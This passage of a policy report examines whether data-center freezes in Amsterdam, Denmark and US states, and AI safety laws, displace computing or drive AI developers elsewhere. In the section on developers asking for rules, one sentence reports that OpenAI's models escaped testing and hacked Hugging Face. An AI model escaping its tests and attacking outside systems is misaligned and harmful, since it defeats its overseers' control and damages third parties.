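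Little of that consumption can count as leakage from the national ban, because the site was already operating in 2021. A better candidate is Microsoft's purchase of 37.5 hectares in Middenmeer for about €44 million, reported in IO+'s *Microsoft buys land in Middenmeer for a new data center* (2026). The land is next to a planned high-voltage substation, but Microsoft has no concrete plans to build there, so the purchase is at most an early step toward a new data center.

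Google broke ground on a €600 million data center in Groningen in April 2024. It already had Dutch data centers, including one near Middenmeer, so it too might have expanded outside Amsterdam even if there had been no freeze. The national ban also stopped capacity from moving within the country. It seems to have paused a 200 MW plan in the northern town of Appingedam, according to DCD's *Microsoft gains construction permission for data center in Hollands Kroon*.

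### In other countries

The DDA makes the strongest claim about displacement abroad. In a 2024 report that DCD quotes, it says the 2019 stop caused international demand to "drop strongly and move to other locations across Europe", especially demand for large blocks of space. The DDA represents data-center companies, which have an interest in showing that restrictions are harmful. Andrew Jay, of the property firm CBRE, agreed that the largest cloud companies were looking elsewhere.

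CBRE's capacity figures are consistent with this. Amsterdam added 62 MW in 2023, the least of the five main European markets. London added the second least, 82 MW, so Frankfurt, Paris and Dublin must each have added at least that much. Amsterdam added nothing in the first quarter of 2024.

Dublin's place in this comparison is surprising because its de facto moratorium had begun two years earlier. Companies were probably still finishing projects with older grid connections. Annual additions can therefore be misleading for several years after a freeze.

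The figures also show why displacement from Amsterdam is hard to detect. Suppose Amsterdam would have matched London without its restrictions. It would then have added another 20 MW in 2023. The other four markets added at least 4 × 82 = 328 MW, so even if all 20 MW had gone to them, it would have made up at most

20 ÷ 328 = 6%

of their growth. The leakage rate would be 100%, but nobody could see it in the totals. If Amsterdam would have added 150 MW, the displaced capacity could be more than four times as large.

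Counts of data centers give little evidence of whether computing moved abroad. The Netherlands had 189 data centers in 2019 and 187 in 2023, but these counts don't measure the sites' size. The number of companies renting out space fell from 111 to 95, which could reflect mergers as well as departures.

There is also less direct evidence than in Johor, where Princeton Digital Group said that Singapore's freeze had influenced its decision to build. Jay and the DDA do not name any project that a company moved out of Amsterdam because of the stop. Meta's data center in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, is weak evidence of such a move because Meta announced it in March 2022, before giving up on Zeewolde. The two projects could have been parts of one European expansion.

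A shortage of electricity is the main rival explanation. Data centers accounted for a third of the grid capacity that Dutch customers had requested, according to the news report discussed in Aerdts (2026), *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Dassen over het NOS-bericht*. New housing has priority over commercial data centers for scarce capacity. Some projects that Amsterdam now refuses might therefore have waited years for a connection anyway, and the city's ban can't have displaced any project that the grid had no capacity to supply.

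Frontier AI training may also have been a small part of what Amsterdam lost. The city attracted data centers mainly because many networks connect there, and training depends much less on those connections.

### Limits reach the host countries

Denmark stood to gain from freezes elsewhere. Its investment office had spent more than a decade courting data centers and had helped attract Apple, Facebook and Google, according to B.T.'s *Danmark lokker datacentre til men nu skal nye bagerst i elkøen* (2026). By 2026, projects waiting to connect to the Danish grid totaled about 60 GW, but the grid could handle a peak of only 7 GW, according to Mediafax's *Danemarca schimbă ordinea de acces la rețeaua electrică*. In March the grid operator, Energinet, suspended new approvals for three months.

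On October 1, 2026, the Danish parliament passed a law that replaced first come, first served with an order of priority. The rules took effect on October 12, according to Mondaq's *Nye regler for elnettet vedtaget* (2026), which lists the categories:

1. households, small businesses and functions critical to society
2. most other projects, including those that replace fossil fuels with electricity
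3. batteries and other energy storage
4. data centers with a large, constant demand

A data center can still connect if it doesn't crowd out higher-priority users, and one that a hospital depends on could move up to the first category. But Energinet can refuse a data center because it expects more important users to apply later. Projects keep the capacity they already have, so the law will mostly affect the next round of investment.

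The law could become a model for other European countries with aging grids, according to Dagens PS's *Ny nödlag*. But Norway's energy minister, Terje Aasland, rejects the idea that politicians should decide which industries get power first (Solberg 2026, *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen*). Britain also abandoned first come, first served, but it gave data centers priority, hoping to benefit from investment in AI, according to Dagens PS.

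Scotland is less welcoming to data centers than the rest of Britain. In September 2026 its parliament voted down a moratorium, but the government began requiring a full environmental assessment for data centers above 50 MW. It will also make no planning decisions on data centers until it finishes new guidance, probably in early 2027, according to ITPro's *Scotland promises greater scrutiny of hyperscale data center applications*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has ruled out a moratorium across Britain.

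### Whether spreading limits reduces leakage

When a country's neighbors also limit data centers, its own freeze pushes less capacity abroad, but more of that capacity goes to distant countries. The supply-and-demand formula from earlier shows both effects. Suppose a freeze removes 100 MW and that, for each 1% rise in price, builders in nearby countries add 5 MW, builders farther away add 3 MW and users give up 2 MW. If the nearby countries then stop accepting new data centers, the price has to rise 20% instead of 10% to fill the gap. The capacity that moves abroad falls from 80 MW to 60 MW, but the amount built farther away rises from 30 MW to 60 MW.

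| Result of removing 100 MW | Nearby countries open | Nearby countries closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in price | 10% | 20% |
| Capacity added nearby | 50 MW | 0 |
| Capacity added farther away | 30 MW | 60 MW |
| Capacity that users give up | 20 MW | 40 MW |
| Leakage rate | 80% | 60% |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the projects that the nearby countries' own limits would displace. But they show that the leakage rate can fall even while building in distant countries doubles. How much the rate falls depends on how easily those distant countries can expand. If they could supply any amount of capacity at today's price, limits in the nearby countries would send projects farther away without lowering the rate.

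The limits have so far made it harder to find a site in northern Europe, but they haven't closed the region to new data centers. Denmark puts data centers last in line for power without banning them, Ireland has reopened its grid to them with conditions, and the British government wants more of them. A company that fails to get power in Denmark can apply in Norway.

In October 2026 the Dutch government called for stricter European standards on data centers' energy and water use (Hartholt, 2026, *Kabinet wil strengere Europese regels voor datacenters*). If every EU country imposed the same standards, a company would gain less by moving from the Netherlands to Spain. But the standards wouldn't add grid capacity, so companies would still go where they could get power soonest.

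Amsterdam gets its land and grid capacity back wherever the data center goes. But the destination can affect emissions more than the leakage rate does, as it did when Bitcoin miners lost access to Sichuan's hydropower. Denmark got about 90% of its electricity from renewable sources in 2025, so if its new law sends a data center to a country that relies on coal or gas, the same computing could cause much higher emissions.

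## The American data-center freezes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several American states paused or restricted new data centers. These measures matter more for frontier AI than the freezes in Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. They are too recent for anyone to measure what companies built elsewhere instead. The evidence so far is mostly forecasts of how much construction the measures will delay, ranging from about 1 GW to almost half of everything planned.

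### What the states did

On June 4, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers that draw more than 20 MW. Governor Hochul didn't sign it, and on July 14 she issued a narrower order that pauses discretionary environmental permits for a year for data centers above 50 MW, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The order also covers expansions, according to DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* (2026). Frontier training clusters need hundreds of megawatts, so the higher threshold doesn't exempt them.

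National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes two pauses in Texas. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections, and the grid operator, ERCOT, immediately stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 MW or more. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), projects might still have been able to go ahead if they generated all their own power or were in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. On September 21, Abbott made it much harder for those projects to proceed by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for any data center.

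The permit pause ended in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election. There was no public sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Its findings are due on December 10, and regulators plan to discuss them on December 17.

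Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. Some developers will get permits before then. The regulator has already issued SpaceX an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

Pennsylvania imposed conditions instead of a pause. An order that Governor Josh Shapiro signed on August 18 requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and get local approval before the state will issue permits, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Oregon also acted that summer.

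Cities, counties and townships have adopted more than 300 moratoriums of their own. Most are meant to give officials time to write standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). On November 3, voters approved another 37 local measures restricting data centers, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, promised an immediate pause.

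### An audit of individual projects

The number of moratoriums is a poor measure of their effect, because many cover places where nobody plans to build. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, used AI agents to help compare each active restriction with records of thousands of projects. It found about 21 GW of planned capacity in areas with moratoriums, but only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Local moratoriums accounted for about 1.5 GW of the likely delays and New York's pause for 0.8 GW.

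SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW of new capacity in the United States in 2027, more than twice as much as in 2026. Even if all the delayed capacity had been due that year, it would have been only

2.3 ÷ 38 = 6%

of the total. Buildings were already going up for 22 GW of the 38, and most of the rest had financing and work under way on the site.

For SemiAnalysis to count a project as delayed, the moratorium had to meet four conditions:

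- It applies to the project's land.
- It is in force.
- It overlaps with the period when the project needs approval.
- It covers the planned use, and the developer can't work around it.

Few moratoriums met all of these conditions. Michigan's 45 moratoriums, for example, affect almost no planned capacity. Google's campus there is on industrial land already zoned for data processing. Brownsville, Texas, removed SpaceX's site from its city limits, so its moratorium doesn't apply there. A Pennsylvania township did delay a project by the developer NorthPoint, because it adopted its moratorium before NorthPoint had applied for a special exception. Local approval slipped to 2027, but NorthPoint is still trying to build there, so the moratorium hasn't displaced the project.

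The audit also accounts for projects that would have been late anyway. If a developer has to wait a year for electrical equipment, a six-month moratorium might not delay the project any further. This makes the audit more useful than a simple count of the capacity in restricted areas.

The audit's most important omission is the Texas permit pause. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, who co-wrote the audit, said a strict state moratorium that blocked even off-grid projects would worry the firm. Abbott's September order was roughly that kind of moratorium, though it lasted only about eight weeks. The audit also can't include projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. Archie Hall of *The Economist* considers this the bigger risk, but guesses that it will affect where data centers go more than whether companies build them.

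Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) fills part of the gap by including Texas. Rystad, an energy research firm, expects Hinojosa's moratorium to delay about 3 GW of data-center capacity if it lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027. The nationwide delay would be about 1 GW without a new pause in Texas, and more than 10 GW if pauses continued for another year.

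These estimates depend on how quickly officials clear the backlog of applications. Rystad assumes approvals arrive two months after a pause ends. If they took six to eight months, the 3 GW delay would grow to about 7 GW.

### Where the 45% figure comes from

A much larger estimate circulated after the elections. According to Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*, Goldman Sachs had found that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centers. CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center* has the same percentage in its headline but doesn't explain it. The article says only that Goldman expects 50–60% of planned capacity to open on schedule.

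The figure may come from this, since 45% is late if 55% opens on time. Goldman's analysts expected about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to arrive on time, and about 50% over two years, according to the American Public Power Association. But projects are late for many reasons, including shortages of equipment and workers, so it would be a mistake to attribute all the lateness to moratoriums.

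The 45% could instead be the share of planned capacity in states that might impose a pause. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* makes this kind of estimate, counting 158.6 GW of planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. That is the most those governors could affect, and some of it would never have been built anyway.

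Goldman's other forecasts don't suggest it expects moratoriums to delay nearly half of construction. In October it said the near-term impact of opposition had been limited, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*. It forecast 64 GW of American capacity at the end of 2026 and 90 GW a year later. After the elections it told clients that any moratoriums would be short-lived, according to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs*. It also said another 52 GW could open in 2028, though new policies might reduce this, according to Reuters' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand*.

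The estimates below look inconsistent mainly because they measure different things.

| Capacity | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 231 GW | Capacity announced for 2027–30 in states that will have Democratic governors | Rystad Energy |
| 158.6 GW | Planned capacity in states whose governor has imposed or promised a pause | Cleanview |
| 21 GW | Planned capacity in areas with moratoriums, without the Texas permit pause | SemiAnalysis |
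| 3 GW | Expected delay if Texas has a new pause until September 2027 | Rystad Energy |
| 2.3 GW | Likely delay from the moratoriums in the SemiAnalysis audit | SemiAnalysis |

As in Johor, announced capacity is a poor guide to what companies will build, and a moratorium can only delay capacity that they would otherwise build. Rystad expects companies to build only 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027–30, and only 16% of that 121 GW, about 19 GW, still needs approval. By comparison, 45% of Cleanview's whole pipeline would be about 174 GW.

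Requests for grid connections are even less reliable. By August, ERCOT had requests for more than 474 GW, over five times the Texas grid's record demand. When it sorted the projects in September, it put only 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from its first planning study.

SemiAnalysis and Rystad are therefore better guides to the next few years than the 45% figure, though they could still be too optimistic. SemiAnalysis said in June that its forecast for data centers that large cloud companies build for themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months. That stability doesn't make the forecast accurate, and the state pauses began after SemiAnalysis reported it.

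### Whether projects move to another state

Companies were already moving projects within the country before New York's pause. In June, the investment bank Jefferies reported that developers were choosing regions where permits and grid connections were easier to get, according to ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД*. Jefferies gave the example of Texas, where companies announced 14 GW of projects in the second quarter of 2026. Trump named Texas as one of the states seeking the projects New York had paused. Less than three weeks after New York acted, Texas also stopped approving large connections.

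Doan, Ford and Eckhouse report in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election* that Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research, an investment research firm, expects the outcome for Texas projects to depend on how far along they are. He expects projects with power, permits and steel to continue, and those with power but no state environmental permits to be 12 to 18 months late. Projects with neither, he says, will "probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere".

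This is a forecast, not a record of projects that moved, but it makes economic sense. As discussed earlier, the cost of moving (M) is close to zero for a cluster that a company hasn't yet built. A developer that has bought land and secured electricity has more to lose by moving. If the new Texas pause ended in September 2027 and approvals took two more months, the developer would wait about ten months. Going elsewhere could mean joining another queue for power, and the average American wait is four years, according to the industry estimate cited earlier. A developer without land, power or permits has much less reason to stay.

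Rystad assumes that companies eventually build every delayed project, so its model can't show how many would move elsewhere. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030. If it opens in the states where it was planned, the pauses will have temporarily reduced computing with almost no leakage. If developers choose Louisiana over Texas, computing will have leaked from Texas but not from the United States.

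The new charges for grid connections could matter more than the pauses, because developers can't avoid them by waiting. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A 1 GW data center might need to put up $1.5 billion, about 5% of the roughly $30 billion it costs to build and equip. This collateral ties up money and credit, even though it is a guarantee rather than a fee.

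Such rules already apply in states with more than half of planned capacity, and pending or promised rules would raise that to about three-quarters, making a move to another state a less reliable way to avoid them. Rystad expects the rules to affect mainly speculative projects, though. A long commitment would be less risky for a company that already has customers for its computing.

### Whether construction will go abroad

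The day after the elections, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data-center plan in Malaysia. Sunnucks presents it as an example of companies looking abroad because of American opposition. The election result is unlikely to have caused the plan, because a company can hardly prepare a project of that size overnight. Alphabet could have been responding to the freezes that began in July, or expecting a Democratic victory. It could also have wanted more capacity in Asia, where, according to Sunnucks, the large American cloud companies were already investing.

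Even if the freezes caused the whole Malaysian investment, it would be a small fraction of the American industry's growth. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the planned $15 billion would pay for about 0.5 GW, roughly half of what Johor already had in mid-2026. SemiAnalysis expects new capacity in the United States in 2027 alone to be 76 times what the plan would pay for.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is even weaker evidence. In it, the company says it is looking for data centers around the world to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States. Those risks could include moratoriums, but also storms, power failures or dependence on a few suppliers. Anthropic submitted an amended filing the day before the elections, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates power of data-center opponents* (2026). If that version already contained the passage, the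 election results can't explain it, although the summer's freezes still might.

Arnold Platz, who runs an AI recycling company in Hungary, told Sunnucks that he would call the trend "diversification, not an exodus", because the capital, chips and customers are in the United States. If the freezes lead a company to build its next data center abroad, they have still diverted computing from the United States. But neither the filing nor Alphabet's announcement shows which American project, if any, the foreign one replaced.

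Stanislav Kazanov of Innowise, a technology consultancy, expects some computing to leave the country but thinks the elections only accelerated an existing trend. He predicts that cloud companies will first try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power. He thinks training is more likely than inference to go abroad, to places such as Malaysia, India, Canada and Mexico. Thomas Anglero, who runs a Norwegian AI firm, argues that American developers need data centers at home to avoid delays. But distance hardly matters for chatbots, as the Texas-to-Tokyo example showed, so most of their inference could move too.

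Export controls are a smaller obstacle for Alphabet than for many foreign developers. Kazanov says any foreign data center would need American permission to import its computers, but the November chip rule lets American companies equip their own sites in Malaysia without a license. The American government could still change that rule.

Companies can also face local opposition abroad. Google recently had to halt work on two data centers in Finland after a public outcry led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

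## When AI developers have threatened to leave

A safety law can affect an AI developer's whole business, while a data-center freeze only deprives it of a site. Since 2023, companies, investors and politicians have warned that safety laws would drive developers out. The table lists the main warnings and what followed. The last row covers Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026. These gave the company an obvious reason to threaten to leave, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

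| Date | Speaker | Rule | Claim | What officials did | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Draft EU AI Act | "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" | Refused to bargain and passed the act in 2024 | Said two days later that it had no plans to leave |
| June 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | California's SB 1047 | A "chilling effect" on AI investment and expansion | Amended and passed the bill, which the governor vetoed | Not a developer |
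| August 2024 | Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman | SB 1047 | Companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" | As above | Not a developer |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | SB 1047 | The bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" | As above | Stayed in San Francisco |
| September 2025 | Unnamed sources, in the Wall Street Journal | California's review of OpenAI's restructuring | OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving | Accepted the restructuring, with conditions | Denied any plan to leave and agreed to keep its headquarters in California |
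| March–June 2026 | Anthropic | Federal blacklisting and an export order | No known threat to leave | A court paused the blacklisting, and the government withdrew the order | Sued over the first, complied with the second and stayed |

Only the 2025 report was about a developer moving itself. Altman was talking about withdrawing a service, and the 2024 warnings were predictions about what other people and companies would do.

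### Altman's remark about Europe

On May 24, 2023, Sam Altman told an audience in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but that there were "technical limits to what's possible", according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations*. Reuters (2023) reported that the draft act would have made companies disclose the copyrighted material they used. Altman told Reuters that the draft went too far, but he had heard it was "going to get pulled back".

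Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said lawmakers wouldn't be "blackmailed by American companies", according to The Decoder (2023). On May 26, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave, DW (2023) reported. In The Decoder's view, OpenAI had never intended to hand the European market to Google.

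Even if OpenAI had carried out its threat to leave Europe, no frontier AI development would have moved, because OpenAI would have kept building its models in the United States. It would have lost its revenue from European customers, who would no longer have had access to ChatGPT.

OpenAI stayed even though the final act still requires developers to publish a summary of the content they train on, which is close to the duty Reuters had singled out.

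### The warnings about SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the bill would reduce AI investment and expansion, according to Fortune (2024), and repeated the investment prediction in a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm was warning of diversion or lost investment rather than relocation.

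In a letter to Wiener dated August 21, OpenAI (2024) predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It didn't say that OpenAI itself would leave, and it quoted Lofgren on the risk that companies might. OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter for national security agencies. A federal law would also apply in other states, such as Texas, so a company that wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for one unless it expected Congress to do nothing.

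Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticize "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to having the state's attorney general and a new state board enforce the bill. But it didn't object to anything the bill would have required developers to do.

Wiener also called the warning about departing talent "nonsensical", because the bill would cover any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation* reports this reply and says, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had paused expanding its San Francisco offices because of the regulatory uncertainty. If that's true, it is the only sign that OpenAI acted on its warning, and the pause didn't last. By September 2025 OpenAI had leased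 about 800,000 square feet of offices and was one of California's fastest-growing tenants, according to Bisnow.

Fortune (2024) reported in August that Wiener had amended the bill in response to the industry's criticism. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so we don't know whether the engineers would have left. Wiener called the veto a setback in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

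### OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025, OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state hindered their plan to turn its business into a for-profit company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The issue was charity law, not AI safety. A $19 billion funding deal was at risk if OpenAI couldn't make the change.

Leaving California might not have freed OpenAI from the state attorney general's supervision. OpenAI's nonprofit parent was already a Delaware corporation, but the attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, according to his agreement with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). To escape his supervision, OpenAI would probably have had to move both its assets and its business out of the state, and he could have sued before it finished.

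Altman eventually told the attorney general, Rob Bonta, that he would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the restructuring, according to Asianet Newsable, citing a later Wall Street Journal report. But OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as central to California's economy. Reminding a state what it would lose if a company left works much like a threat to leave and is easier to deny. The preamble to the agreement repeats the argument, crediting OpenAI with thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state.

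Bonta had been prepared to sue, but he accepted the restructuring in return for commitments, including that the nonprofit's safety committee would keep its power to halt the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, but this promise doesn't mention data centers and is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. OpenAI's nonprofit also only has to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to move the headquarters out of the state.

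### Anthropic's disputes in 2026

On March 4, 2026, the US Department of War formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or weapons. Anthropic's chief executive responded that the company saw "no choice but to challenge it in court" (Amodei, 2026).

Britain saw an opportunity and tried to persuade Anthropic to expand there, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Parameter (2026). The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) reports that Anthropic did expand in London that April. This could be diversion, but a company growing so quickly might well have expanded there anyway.

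The June export order brought more calls for Anthropic to move. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech, AI Firms Should* (2026) urged AI companies to leave the United States and offer investment to a foreign government in return for a promise not to interfere. Lancieri and colleagues predict this kind of bargain, but a commentator proposed this one, not Anthropic.

Later that month an Austrian official, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but didn't say whether he meant a subsidiary, an equity stake or something else, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026).

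Governments were therefore competing for a company that hadn't publicly asked to move. At the end of October, Anthropic's headquarters were still in San Francisco. However, Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the company's stock market filing warned that the US government might target it, including through "immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Visa restrictions could push researchers abroad even if the company stayed.

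### Why moving doesn't get a company around a market rule

Wiener's reply to OpenAI applies to any rule about who may sell in a market, including the EU AI Act. A company that moves away but keeps its customers in that market must still follow the rule, so it pays to move without reducing its compliance costs.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that complying costs 20, moving costs 15 and the regulated market is worth 25 to the company. The table shows what each choice would cost.

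| | Keep selling and comply | Stop selling there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 20 | 25 |
| Move | 35 | 40 |

Moving adds 15 in both columns, so it is never the best choice. If complying cost 30 instead of 20, the company would stop selling, but it still wouldn't move. Moving makes sense only if the rule depends on where the company is or where it does its work. If this rule covered only companies based in the state, moving would cost 15 and save 20.

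When a company threatens to leave because of a market rule, the believable threat is that it will withhold a product. Even that would be expensive in California, because the developer would have to turn away more than one in ten Americans, including its own employees there.

The argument is weaker for a company that makes little money in a market, because it gives up little by leaving. Moving could also help a company that intends to break a country's rules, since the government may find it hard to enforce them against a company with no staff or property there.

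### Products that companies kept out of the EU

Apple and Meta have withheld AI products from Europeans. Both blamed European rules, mainly those on competition and personal data rather than AI safety.

| Product | What the company said | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features | In June 2024, that EU competition rules could force it to weaken privacy and security | Reached European iPhones in spring 2025 |
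| iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac (not an AI feature) | The same | Still unavailable in the EU at the end of 2025 |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | In September 2025, that it needed more time because of the same competition rules | Released in the EU in December 2025 |
| Meta AI, a chatbot | In June 2024, that Ireland's privacy regulator had asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts | A text version launched in the EU in March 2025 |
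| Meta's Llama models that handle images as well as text | In July 2024, that Europe's regulation was too unpredictable | The licenses for Llama 3.2's image models and Llama 4 excluded companies based in the EU |

Most of these products arrived within a year. The delays still did European users some harm, and the threat to withhold a product is more credible than the threat to move. Withholding is also easy to reverse. Apple could switch on its features in Europe with a software update, but a company that had moved its laboratory to Dubai would find it much harder to move back.

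None of this moved AI development, since Apple and Meta kept building the products outside Europe. Meta's exclusion of Europeans was also only partial, because its licenses still let them use other companies' products that contained its models.

For someone worried about dangerous models, withholding one from Europe helps only in part. Europeans are less exposed to it and its developer earns less from them, but the model still exists.

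### Whether any developer left because of a safety law

No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters or research because of the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The strength of this evidence varies by law.

California is the best test, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they try to prevent public safety risks. OpenAI had opposed the bill, but less than a month after the signing it agreed to keep its headquarters in the state. Anthropic published its compliance plan before the law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

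New York and Illinois are much weaker tests. The leading developers have no headquarters in either state to move, and New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. Most frontier developers in Europe were already foreign. The main exception, Mistral, has stayed in Paris.

Companies can move between states easily, and they sometimes leave California over a law. In July 2024, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas, and he blamed a California law on what schools tell parents about children's gender identity. SpaceX later absorbed his AI company, xAI, so one frontier developer now has a parent company based in Texas. But AI safety law wasn't the reason for the move, and a month after the announcement Musk endorsed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

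### What the threats achieved

A threat can change a law even if lawmakers think it's probably a bluff. By the agreement's own figure, OpenAI is worth over a billion dollars a year to California. If officials think there is a 5% chance that a rule would drive it out, the expected loss is

0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million a year

They might drop a provision they value at less than this, even though they are 95% sure the company would stay. Threatening to leave does the company little harm. Altman withdrew his threat within two days, and OpenAI faced little more than criticism.

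It is hard to tell whether warnings that AI developers would leave affected the outcome of SB 1047. Wiener weakened the bill and Newsom vetoed it, as the companies wanted. But the companies had also argued that it would harm innovation and that regulation was Congress's job, and Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation had urged a veto. Newsom's veto message mainly criticized the bill for judging models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. The warnings may have helped, though probably as one argument among several.

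In Europe, Altman's threat to leave may have backfired, since politicians responded by saying publicly that they wouldn't give in. Lawmakers could still have softened the text of the law afterwards, and Altman said he had heard, before making the threat, that they would.

This makes the lack of departures less reassuring, because if governments drop the rules that might have driven companies out, only rules that companies can tolerate remain. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 mostly requires them to publish information. Nobody left over SB 53, which is good evidence that a transparency law doesn't drive developers away. It is much weaker evidence about how they would respond to a law that could stop a release, and almost no evidence about how they would respond to a ban on training.

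### Developers that ask for rules

By late 2026, leading developers were asking for stricter laws. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026). In October, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal goes well beyond what SB 53 requires.

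On December 2, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for limits on frontier AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Axios. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits, and a 60-to-90-day pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

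AI companies may have come to want regulation partly because the alternative had become worse. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules*, reports that after the export order against Anthropic, executives told Politico that the Trump administration's improvised controls did more damage than anything President Biden had proposed. Companies can plan for a written law more easily than for a letter that takes effect the same day.

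Critics suspect that AI companies seek regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's December plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In September he had argued that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it, according to Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

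The charge is most convincing for rules with a fixed cost. If safety testing costs $25 million, the rough estimate mentioned earlier, it adds 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 10% to the cost of a $250 million one. A law can avoid this by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 does.

Whether Amodei's pause would favor incumbents depends on whom it covers. If it applied only to the leading companies, a developer six months behind could close up to half the gap during each 90-day pause. If every developer had to pause on reaching the same level, the leaders would keep their lead.

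Sacks's alternative, voluntary restraint, also has a problem, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to rivals that don't. That is a good reason to want a law that binds everyone, even if the companies asking for it are also acting in their own interest.

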